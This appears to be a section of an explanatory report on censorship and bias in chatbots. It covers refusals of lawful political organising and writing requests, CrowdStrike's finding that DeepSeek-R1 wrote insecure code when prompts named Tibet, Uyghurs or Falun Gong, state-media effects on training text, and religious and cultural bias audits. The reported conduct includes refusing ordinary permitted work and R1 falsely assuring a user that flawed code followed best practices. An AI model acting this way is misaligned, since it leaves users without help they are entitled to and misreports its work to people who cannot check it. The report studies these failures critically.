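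The researchers added 12 non-political requests, on subjects such as a charity book drive, to check whether models were reluctant to help organise anything. Asking for help with organising raised refusals of these requests by about 8 points. The increase was almost 19 points larger for political requests, but this estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only four models. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a method that accounts for the small number of models.

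Results also varied widely between companies. Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and 19 for Kimi K2.6, but made almost no difference for DeepSeek (−2 points). DeepSeek also had the largest gap between China and foreign democracies, so it seems to have reacted mainly to the country rather than to what the user wanted to do there.

Mistaking criticism for organising does not explain why the models refused it. In a separate test in Chinese, the researchers asked the same four models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified political criticism as involving no organising 95.2% of the time. When asked to classify requests about organising in China, Doubao refused 61 out of 72 times.

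The refusals to help people write matter most for accuracy. These requests asked for an opinion piece that used official statistics, weighed its sources and answered opposing arguments fairly. When a model refuses, the user gets neither the facts nor help with the wording.

When asked to help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city, Kimi gave a practical plan for organising it. For petitions in Chinese cities, it said that citizens may express their opinions in accordance with the law and pointed the user to official channels. This could mislead a user into thinking the petition was unlawful, though Kimi had not said so.

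The gap between China and foreign democracies was much smaller when the researchers asked in Chinese, at about 18 points. It rose to 32 points when they also counted responses that gave only partial, heavily qualified help. The effect of organising was almost the same in both languages.

### Computer code and politically sensitive names

The clearest errors in these name-swapping tests are security flaws in computer code, because a political answer can be hard to score, while a program that lets strangers read its users' passwords is plainly defective. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned groups or places that are sensitive in China.

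CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, wrote 50 programming tasks, such as handling a database or a payment. It gave the model a standing instruction describing the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, then added details about the customer. In one version, the customer was a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Other versions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. None of these details should have affected the code the model wrote.

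The company tested 121 combinations of details and ran each task five times per combination, producing 30,250 responses from each model. It ran R1's open weights directly, so DeepSeek's service filter could not have affected the results. Another AI model rated the security of each program from 1 to 5. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable programs when compared with a person's ratings of 85 of them.

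With no added details, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the instruction said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

In one example, R1 wrote a secure program to process PayPal payments when the prompt gave no details about the customer. When the prompt named a financial institution in Tibet as the customer, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely and produced a program that was not valid in the required language. It then falsely assured the user that the program followed "PayPal's best practices". A customer without programming skills could not have spotted the error.

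CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The result looked complete but had no working login check, so anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, R1 stored passwords insecurely or without any protection in 35% of attempts. Websites for a football fan club had much less severe flaws.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. It often planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. Refusing may do less harm than writing an insecure program that the customer might put online, since a customer who is refused can hire a programmer instead.

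The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it first appears, for several reasons:

- The comparison changed two things. The 19% figure comes from instructions with no details at all, while the 27.2% figure comes from instructions that mentioned both an industrial control system and Tibet. A fairer comparison would use an industrial control system in the United States.
- Each combination produced at most 250 programs, so 27.2% means about 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. Among 121 combinations, the highest could reach roughly 25% by chance even if the details had no effect.
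- The only real country without an obvious political dispute on CrowdStrike's list was the United States. R1 may write worse code for any customer in a place that seldom appears in programming examples, such as Bhutan. Liu and colleagues used invented towns to rule out this kind of explanation, but CrowdStrike had no equivalent.

CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong generally led to significantly less secure code, which would be harder to explain by chance. But it gives a rate for only one combination, the Tibet control system. The AI rater's mistakes are a smaller concern. If they were equally common for every customer, they would tend to hide a real difference, though the rater could have judged code more harshly when it contained a sensitive name.

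CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests something like emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line might have taught it to associate these groups with something bad, which might then have affected the code it wrote. The company did not test this explanation.

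CrowdStrike sells security products, and its article on the risks of AI coding assistants ends by inviting readers to try one of those products. This commercial interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the test and publish the rate for each combination. Repeating it should be fairly easy, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run the same model.

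## Tests of language and of state media in training data

The American models that refused some of Liu and colleagues' requests about political activity in China may have learned this caution from their training text. A government that controls its country's press also controls much of the text published online there, and AI companies around the world collect that text.

### How a model can inherit a censored record

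A government can distort training text by removing pages or by adding them. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages about Dana Orvik, a former water minister of the invented country Karsenia, in the country's language, Karsenian. Of these, 500 mention Orvik's conviction for bribery. The government deletes 400 of those 500, so only 100 of the remaining 600 pages, or 17%, mention the conviction. It then orders newspapers to print an article about Orvik's water pipes that leaves out the conviction, and the article appears on 900 more pages. The share falls to 100 out of 1,500, or 7%.

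A California company that later collects these pages may have no contact with the Karsenian government, no rule about Orvik and no filter. Its model could still answer a question in Karsenian by describing the pipes and leaving out the bribes. The same model might mention the conviction in English, because the government could not delete foreign pages.

### Official wording in an open training collection

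In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies to look for this effect. They concentrated on state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it. They had 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

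Their first study searched for this text in CulturaX, an open collection of training text built from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The Chinese part of CulturaX has about 189 million documents. A program compared documents by their five-word sequences and counted a match when two scored at least 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked pairs just above this threshold. One judged that in 86% of them, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source, and the other assistant put the figure at 95%.

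About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the data, matched official wording. The rate was similar for documents that mentioned football or the weather, but ranged from 3% to 24% for those that mentioned political leaders and institutions. The 24% applies only to documents about plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee, not to all Chinese text on politics.

Waight and colleagues point out that the matching documents outnumber those from the Chinese Wikipedia's own website by about 41 to 1. This comparison is uneven because the matching documents were identified by copied text, while the Wikipedia documents were identified only by web address. When the researchers searched for the text of Wikipedia articles in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

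About 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. A developer who blocked every Chinese state news site would therefore still collect most of this text.

The study establishes that official wording is common in text that developers can easily obtain, but not that any particular company trained on that text. A match also doesn't show that a page supports the government, since a foreign newspaper might quote a party announcement at length to criticise it.

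### Phrases that models can recite

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so the second study tested whether their models could reproduce official phrases. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's continuation nearly matched the original.

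The five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These rates are substantial because models can recite only a small part of their training text. The rates were also at least as high as those for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages.

Although official phrases are full of set formulas, Waight and colleagues estimate that they were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, so the models are unlikely to have completed them by guessing. The models may still have learned the phrases from quotations on unofficial pages. Reproducing a phrase also doesn't mean that the phrase has influenced a model's other answers. One of the ordinary phrases that a model reproduced was a notice from the news portal Sina that publishing an article does not imply agreement with it.

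### Adding scripted news to a model

The third study tested for influence directly. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model originally trained on very little Chinese text, on Chinese documents. They trained one version on news articles that the government had scripted. They trained another on state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, on similar topics and from the same years. They trained a third on ordinary web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that matched official text.

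All the versions then received the same training in English on how to answer questions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama model not trained on the extra documents, and chose the more favourable answer. If the extra text had no effect, each version would win about 50% of these comparisons. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model won almost 80% when asked in Chinese.

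This is the paper's best causal evidence, because the researchers controlled the text the model was trained on. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, though by less, so part of the change came from training on more Chinese text of any kind. The larger effect of the scripted news is harder to attribute to causes other than the scripting, since the unscripted articles covered similar events.

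The 80% figure isn't an estimate of what happens in commercial models. The model was trained on the scripted news last, and text seen late in training tends to have more effect. Scripted news also made up all of the extra text, whereas matches make up less than 2% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The experiment only added text, so it did not test what happens when a government removes criticism.

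The influence was strongest in Chinese but spread to other languages, including English. Of the other languages and scripts tested, those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, showed the strongest influence. This difference between languages gave the researchers a way to test commercial models, whose training they couldn't alter. If those models had learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

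### The same question in Chinese and English

Pan and Xu had found that models refused more often in Chinese. Waight and colleagues examined the content of the answers. In their fourth study, they asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable answer in each pair. They used translation to show both answers in the same language, so the assistants could not tell which had originally been in Chinese.

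The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time when the question was about China. For questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what chance would produce, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more polite in Chinese.

The researchers then used AI judges to compare four models on a larger set of 828 questions about six countries. For the questions about China, the judges preferred the Chinese version this often:

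- Claude 3 Sonnet: 68.8%
- GPT-3.5: 72.6%
- GPT-4o: 84.0%
- Claude 3 Opus: 88.2%

These percentages show how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were all only slightly more favourable would score 100%.

The main explanation other than state influence is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even when no official tells them what to write. The models also tended to be more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Patriotism can't explain that, but friendly coverage in Chinese state media could. However, Chinese writers' own views of those countries might have the same effect. A company could also have trained its model differently for Chinese-speaking users.

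### Questions from real users

Researchers who write their own questions may choose ones that produce large differences, so for the fifth study Waight and colleagues took 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

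This makes it unlikely that the researchers' choice of questions caused the gap, but the gap could still come from Chinese writers' own views or from separate training for Chinese users. WildChat's users also received free access in return for sharing their conversations, so they may not be typical.

The conversations show how slanted wording could spread. The researchers estimate that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language chats began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such chats, 46 users wanted the chatbot to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. People who read the finished essays and documents might not know that a chatbot wrote them or which newspapers influenced the wording.

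### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language. The national press probably supplies much of the training text about national politics in these languages. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the local language.

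The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answers were more favourable than the English ones. The comparison used RSF's annual press freedom index, and other measures gave similar results. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while some answers from the other models were less favourable in the local language.

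A correlation across countries can have other causes. Countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark or Norway in wealth, political culture and how much text their people put online, and a model may handle Turkmen much worse than Norwegian. To check whether some languages produce more favorable answers about any country, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern appeared only when they asked about the country where the language is spoken.

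The same mechanism may also spread useful information. In a small additional test on national vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities influence models' answers, which might benefit parents who ask in the local language.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state influence best explains all six together. This is a reasonable argument for some influence, since the third study shows that the mechanism can work and the others show the expected traces of it. It doesn't establish how much of the language gap in any commercial model comes from state media. The researchers also write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past.

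### Is English a fair comparison?

The language tests measure only how much more favourable a model's answers are in the local language than in English. English text has national slants of its own, so a large gap between Chinese and English answers could mean that Chinese text is too favourable to Beijing, that English text is unfair to Beijing, or both.

Waight and colleagues chose English because most training text is in English and earlier research suggests that models use it as an internal pivot when they process other languages. This is a reason to treat English as a model's default, but it does not show that English text is neutral, and perhaps no language's text is.

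A general slant in English text would not matter much for the 37 countries, because if it were equally harsh on every foreign government, E would be lower by the same amount everywhere and the link with press freedom would remain. The objection is more serious if English text is especially harsh on governments that control the press, perhaps because they do more that deserves criticism. The gap would then be larger for those countries even if their own newspapers were balanced.

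To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison on 30% of the questions, with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. The pattern held for all the models except Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. Chinese text probably doesn't reflect the American press's view of Vietnam or Turkmenistan, so a slant in English text is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

English text also contains state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and examines how much state media appears in web crawls. Among state media pages in English, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. If these pages make English answers more favourable to those governments, L − E will understate the influence of state media.

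### Newer models

Waight and colleagues tested commercial models between late 2023 and early 2025, and companies have since replaced those models. They later repeated three of the studies on newer models and published the results on their project website. *Model Audit*, the page on Chinese and English prompts, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine answered Chinese prompts about China's leaders and institutions more favourably than English ones. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also persists in the newer models.

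In the *Nature* paper, refusals went to the judge like any other answer, but in the repeated tests the researchers dropped every question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in the Chinese-English test and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, so the results for these models cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models recite official phrases more often than older ones. Some of the increase may come from the method, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without commentary. They also adopted a matching rule that can only raise the number of matches, so the new rates aren't directly comparable with those in the paper.

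Comparing a model's answers across languages can't detect a bias that is equally strong in all of them. The judges found DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, but the English answers were already very favourable, and one described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models' answers in the same language, and V4 Pro's were the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

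### One language in two scripts

Switching from Chinese to English changes the grammar and vocabulary as well as the press that supplied the training text. In *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (2024), Ahmed and Knockel proposed a narrower comparison between simplified and traditional Chinese characters. People in mainland China write in simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words in the same order in both scripts, but computers store many of the characters under different codes, so a model receives different input.

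This early paper by Ahmed and Knockel offered a plan and some examples, but no systematic results. In the examples, answers in simplified characters tended to skip over human rights abuses that answers in traditional characters described. They also searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules and found pages from all except the website of Macao's government.

For *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt asked seven American models to "tell me about" 582 terms that Chinese platforms censor, 500 people whom China had detained, and 65 political, religious and American subjects, with 491 ordinary nouns as a control. They asked each question ten times in each script.

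To score the answers, the researchers built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. They trained it on articles from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that must follow Chinese censorship rules, and from the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The classifier might have learned only to tell the two encyclopedias apart by style, so they also tested it on news. It correctly classified 93% of articles from Chinese state media and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*, or 91% overall.

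That is a useful check, but state media and *The New York Times* also differ in style and choice of subject. The 91% measures how well the classifier separates two kinds of publication, not how often it is right about whether a censor has affected a chatbot's answer. An entirely accurate answer could resemble Baidu Baike.

For GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two versions of Gemini 1.5, the classifier labelled significantly more answers as censored when the question was in simplified characters. Llama also showed a significant difference for the ordinary nouns, so something other than censorship may have affected its answers. For the two Claude models, the classifier labelled almost none of the simplified answers as censored but a substantial share of the traditional ones, the reverse of the expected pattern.

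Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models showed evidence of what they call censorship bias, but only GPT-4o, when asked in Chinese, showed evidence on all four of their measures. They also counted a significant difference in refusals as possible evidence regardless of which script had more refusals. In total, the models refused 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified ones, which isn't what one would expect if mainland text had made them more reluctant to answer.

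The researchers say that they cannot firmly establish the cause because they don't know what text the models were trained on. They describe an earlier experiment in which Yang and Roberts avoided this problem by training two programs on known text, one on Baidu Baike and the other on the Chinese Wikipedia. The programs learned word associations and were much simpler than a chatbot. The two programs associated very different adjectives with subjects that China censors.

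Comparing a model's answers in simplified and traditional Chinese characters may understate the effect of state media. In the Llama experiment, training on scripted news in simplified characters also changed answers in traditional characters, so neither script provides a baseline free of that influence.

### Mixed results for Russian

The 37 countries do not include Russia or the Gulf states, because Russian and Arabic have many speakers in other countries. Studies of Russian have reached different results. Ahmed and colleagues describe research by Urman and Makhortykh, who asked chatbots about the Russian government in Ukrainian, Russian and English. Google's chatbot followed Russian information controls more closely in Russian and was prone to giving false information about Vladimir Putin's opponents. The cause may have been Google's safeguards rather than the chatbot's training text.

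*BIPOLAR* (2025) reports that the language of statements about the war between Russia and Ukraine had only marginal effects on models' responses. Telling a model to answer as a Russian or Ukrainian citizen changed its responses much more, in favour of that citizen's side. The test translated only the statement, not the rest of the prompt, which may have weakened the effect of language. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model repeats a government's views whenever it is prompted in that government's language.

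### Which part of a changed answer is false?

Waight and colleagues had judges choose the answer that reflected more positively on a country or leader, not the more accurate one. Some of their prompts have no correct answer, such as one that asks the model to complete a sentence beginning with "my opinion on" and a leader's name. Others ask whether a country is totalitarian. Some scholars consider today's China authoritarian but not totalitarian, so the more favourable answer could be the more accurate one.

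In the paper's main example, the researchers asked the versions of Llama, in Chinese, "Is China an autocracy?" The versions with extra training were each trained on 64,000 additional documents.

| Extra training text | Answer, in brief | Main factual problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | Autocratic, with power in the central government | A weak reason, since democracies can also be centralised |
| Ordinary web pages | Autocratic, with a government led by the Communist Party | None |
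| Unscripted state-controlled news | Not autocratic, but a hybrid that separates party and government | The party and the government are not separate |
| Scripted news | Not autocratic, but a democratic country | False in the usual sense of "democratic" |

Whether China is an autocracy depends partly on the definition. Chinese citizens vote directly only for local congresses, and no party can compete with the Communist Party for national power. China is therefore not a democracy if the term means a country whose voters can replace the national government.

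The scripted-news model supported its answer by saying that China's system "fully reflects people's democracy". "People's democracy" is a term from party doctrine, which uses "democracy" in a different sense. The model could accurately have attributed this description to the party, but it stated it as fact, so someone who asked about autocracy in the ordinary sense would get a wrong answer. A fact-checker also couldn't settle whether the system "fully reflects" anything, because that is a judgement.

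The clearest factual error came from the model trained on unscripted news, whose answer described China as separating the party from the government. China's constitution makes the party's leadership a defining feature of its political system. A judge of favourability would rank this answer below the one from the model trained on scripted news, although its error is easier to prove.

Even the model with no extra training gave a poor explanation. It classified China correctly by the usual definition, but the reason it gave, a powerful central government, also applies to France. The model trained on ordinary web pages gave the most informative answer because it mentioned the party. These four answers are examples and can't show how often each kind of error occurs.

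Omissions can matter more than errors. Ahmed and colleagues give two replies from ChatGPT to a request for information about the Uyghurs. The reply in simplified characters described their language, farming, festivals and food, then mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, but omitted the well-documented detentions. The reply in traditional characters described surveillance, mass camps and genocide. It stated the accusation of genocide as settled, although governments disagree about whether that legal term applies, but a reader would still learn much more from it than from the first reply.

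### Counting false claims in two languages

In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread. One prompt asked neutrally whether the claim was true, and another assumed that it was. Lin and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, scored the answers separately for falsehoods and for favourable wording.

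The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers in Mandarin and 24% of those in English. Stock propaganda phrases, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones. The relative gap between the languages was smaller for falsehoods than for official wording. Measuring only favourability would have missed this difference.

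Each chatbot gave only 20 answers in each language, so one answer changes its score by five percentage points. Meta's chatbot, which had the largest relative gap, gave two false answers in English and five in Mandarin. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. All ten claims favoured China, so the test can't show whether the chatbots also repeat falsehoods that favour other governments.

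The audit also can't isolate the effect of training text, because many of the chatbots searched the live web. The French company Mistral's chatbot was asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te, and it replied that there was no credible evidence of one. When asked in Mandarin, it answered yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The citation at least lets users judge the source, which they can't do when a model repeats something from its training.

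*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that models' answers about territorial disputes diverged more between languages when the models drew on articles from various countries' state media, especially articles that governments had aimed at foreign audiences. Removing state media from the training text would therefore not solve the problem for a chatbot that searches the web. Mistral told Lin and Blachez that it filters disinformation out of its training text and blocks untrustworthy sites from its chatbot's searches, yet the chatbot still relied on Xinhua for the petition.

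## Religion, race, gender and sexuality

Chatbots also restrict what they write about religion, race, gender and sexuality, mostly to avoid demeaning people. Rules against offence tend to name a subject and cover every kind of request about it. China's standard for chatbots, for example, recommends keyword lists on discrimination by ethnicity, belief and gender, and a keyword can't distinguish an insult from a history question. These are three different kinds of request:

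| Request | About religion | About gender | Can the answer be inaccurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult or joke | Write a joke mocking Joseph Smith, who founded the Latter-day Saint movement | Write a joke about women drivers | No, though it can be cruel |
| A question of doctrine or value | Was Joseph Smith a prophet? | Should women be priests? | Not in the plain sense, because the answer depends on belief |
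| A question of fact | Did Joseph Smith have more than one wife? | Do men commit more murders than women? | Yes |

A chatbot's refusal to write the joke does not make the user less informed. The correct answer to both factual questions is yes, so answering no would be wrong and refusing to answer would withhold a fact.

A question about values can become a factual one when the user asks what a particular group believes. For example, whether homosexuality is wrong is a moral question, but a survey can estimate how many Egyptians think it is.

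### Jokes about different groups

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse jokes about some groups more than others. The researchers wrote 80 requests for jokes, half of them worded as harmless and half as malicious. Each request named a speaker and a target, such as a Christian joking about a Muslim, and they then swapped the two. They did this for 33 identities in ten categories.

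The table shows each model's refusal rate for the joke described minus its refusal rate for the same joke with the roles reversed, in percentage points. These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories, so they overstate the typical difference.

| Speaker and target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White person about a Black person | 16 | 44 | 44 | 34 | 25 |
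| Straight person about a gay person | 45 | 38 | 41 | 25 | 5 |
| Man about a woman | 33 | 25 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Atheist about a Jewish person | 31 | 15 | 25 | 9 | 4 |

DeepSeek's model was the only Chinese one in the test, and its results resemble those of the American models other than Grok. Chinese and American speech laws differ greatly, so the resemblance probably comes from similar training text or safety training.

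The gaps between religions were generally smaller. Excluding Grok, the models refused an average of 73% of requests for a Christian joking about a Muslim and 60% for the reverse. They therefore refused most requests for religious humour either way, although half of the requests were openly malicious.

People can reasonably disagree about whether models should treat these jokes alike, since a joke about a vulnerable group may do more harm, but neither policy would misinform anyone. Kim and colleagues argue that a model should refuse malicious jokes and allow harmless ones, whichever group they target.

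Some refusals were hard to notice, however. When a user asked for a mocking joke, a model might write a friendly one without mentioning the change. The researchers counted this as a refusal.

These jokes targeted believers, whereas blasphemy laws mainly protect prophets, gods and scriptures. Researchers could test satire directly by asking chatbots for the same comic sketch about Muhammad, Jesus, Krishna and Joseph Smith. They could also ask historical questions about each figure and score the answers for accuracy. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, so there is little basis for saying that chatbots protect one of these figures more than another.

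### What counts as hateful in different countries

To train a model to refuse hateful requests, a company needs a definition of which requests are hateful, and people in different countries often disagree about this. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) collected 1,580 English social media posts. Five people in each of five countries labeled each post: Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The majority label in each country became that country's label.

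All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. For example, a post that used a slur for Travellers was labelled hateful by every country except Australia.

Any two groups of five people will disagree about some posts, so Lee and colleagues also grouped the same annotators at random, regardless of nationality. These random groups generally agreed with each other more often than the national groups did, so nationality makes a difference. But some of the disagreement is ordinary difference of opinion, and the researchers found that much of it concerned sarcasm and divisive topics.

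*Multi3Hate* (2024) reports a similar result for 300 memes labelled by people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. The labels from all five countries matched for 44% of the memes. Under the American labels, 51% of the memes were hateful, compared with 63% under the Chinese labels, so a filter that followed the Chinese labels would block 36 more memes than one that followed the American labels.

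Lee and colleagues also asked language models to label the posts. The models' labels tended to match those from Australia, Britain and the United States better than those from Singapore and South Africa. A chatbot sold worldwide may therefore judge what is offensive by the standards of a few English-speaking countries.

None of these labels indicates whether a post is true. A hateful post can contain an accurate statistic, and a model that learns to avoid anything like the post may also avoid the statistic.

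### Refusals set off by the name of a religion

Safety training meant to prevent hatred can also block harmless requests. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told models to adopt an identity, such as "practising Catholic", and name the main emotion they would feel at an event, such as a grandmother's death. Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023, refused 56% of the time when the identity was Jewish and 32% when it was Muslim. It refused between 6% and 9% of the time for Catholic, Hindu and Protestant identities, and almost never for non-religious ones.

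Meta's next generation of models, Llama 3, refused much less often. The smaller of the two models tested refused 7% to 8% of the time for Jewish and Muslim identities, the larger one refused less than 0.1% of the time, and GPT-4o never refused.

Fewer refusals did not always mean better answers. When the smaller Llama 3 model answered as a Jewish person, the "emotion" it named was very often *kvetch*, a Yiddish word for complaining. This repeated a stereotype that a refusal would have avoided.

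Companies had a reason to be cautious about religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. In that research, 66% of the model's completions of text about Muslims mentioned violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religious groups.

### Advice on changing religion

Israelsen and colleagues tested whether newer models favour some religions when they give advice. They told 20 models that the user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. They used 14 identities, including atheist and agnostic, which gave 182 combinations of old and new identity and 3,640 answers.

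GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1, for strongly discouraging the change, to 7, for strongly encouraging it. Six people also scored 28 of the answers, and their scores were mostly close to GPT-5.4's.

For each religion, the researchers compared J, the average score of answers about joining it, with L, the average score of answers about leaving it. J − L is positive if a model encourages joining a religion more than leaving it. A model that urged caution about every change, or welcomed every change, would have a J − L of about zero for every religion.

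All 20 models treated some religions differently from others. On average, J − L was highest for Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs and lowest for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The odds that a model would encourage someone to join the Jehovah's Witnesses were 67% lower than for the Catholic Church, and the odds that it would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher.

The averages hide disagreements between models. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max disfavoured Buddhism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it. The developer's country does not explain this split, because two of the four models that disfavoured Buddhism are American and two are Chinese. Grok 4.20 had the largest differences between joining and leaving. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changing religion in general, while the other companies' models tended to encourage it.

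Advice can be inaccurate only in the reasons given for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user who felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about the group's failed prophecies and the psychological harm of leaving it. If such warnings are correct, they justify some difference in treatment. Several countries punish people for leaving Islam, so an answer that warned only Muslim users who want to leave their religion about prosecution could be uneven but accurate.

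Other differences are harder to defend. When a lifelong Catholic felt drawn to agnosticism, Llama 4 Maverick advised exploring these doubts through prayer and scripture, which assumes the faith the user was questioning. Israelsen and colleagues did not check the facts in the answers, and they leave open how much of the asymmetry is bias.

The researchers asked every question in English, so the study doesn't test whether the advice changes with the user's language. Most of them work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, one of the 14 groups in the test. That gives them a stake in how chatbots treat minority religions, although Latter-day Saints were not among the three most favoured or the three least favoured groups.

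### When "I don't know" prevents a wrong ruling

Questions about religious law can have checkable answers if the user names the tradition. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, which sometimes disagree. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe a funeral prayer when the body is absent, but the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 120 questions of this sort from an Arabic encyclopedia of Islamic law. It put each question to the models in Arabic and English, asking for the position of each school. GPT-4o scored the answers as fully correct, partly correct or wrong. The table shows four of the models and leaves out partly correct answers.

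| Model | Developer's country | Fully correct, English | Wrong, English | Fully correct, Arabic | Wrong, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 46% | 17% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | United States | 41% | 16% | 26% | 23% |
| Fanar | Qatar | 37% | 26% | 28% | 24% |
| Allam | Saudi Arabia | 24% | 40% | 9% | 46% |

All six models gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic, even though the questions came from an Arabic source. The two Gulf models had no clear advantage in Arabic, perhaps because both are small. Fanar matched GPT-4o on fully correct answers, but Allam did much worse.

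The researchers then repeated a tenth of the questions with a warning that the model would go to jail unless it replied "I don't know" whenever it had the slightest doubt. In Arabic, Gemini declined 90% of the questions, answered about 9% correctly and got about 1% wrong. Without the warning, 26% of its answers to the full set were fully correct and 23% were wrong. The comparison is rough because the second test had only 48 questions per language and used a different scoring method, but declining seems to have removed nearly all of Gemini's errors and most of its correct answers.

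The warnings did not work for every model. With an even sterner version, Fanar declined only 4% of the English questions and got 54% wrong.

Declining to answer also withholds some correct answers, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong ruling on divorce could have serious consequences for someone who follows it, whereas a user who reads "I don't know" can ask a scholar. The reply also honestly tells the user why there is no answer, unlike a refusal that treats an ordinary question as offensive.

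### What people in the Middle East think about sexuality and gender

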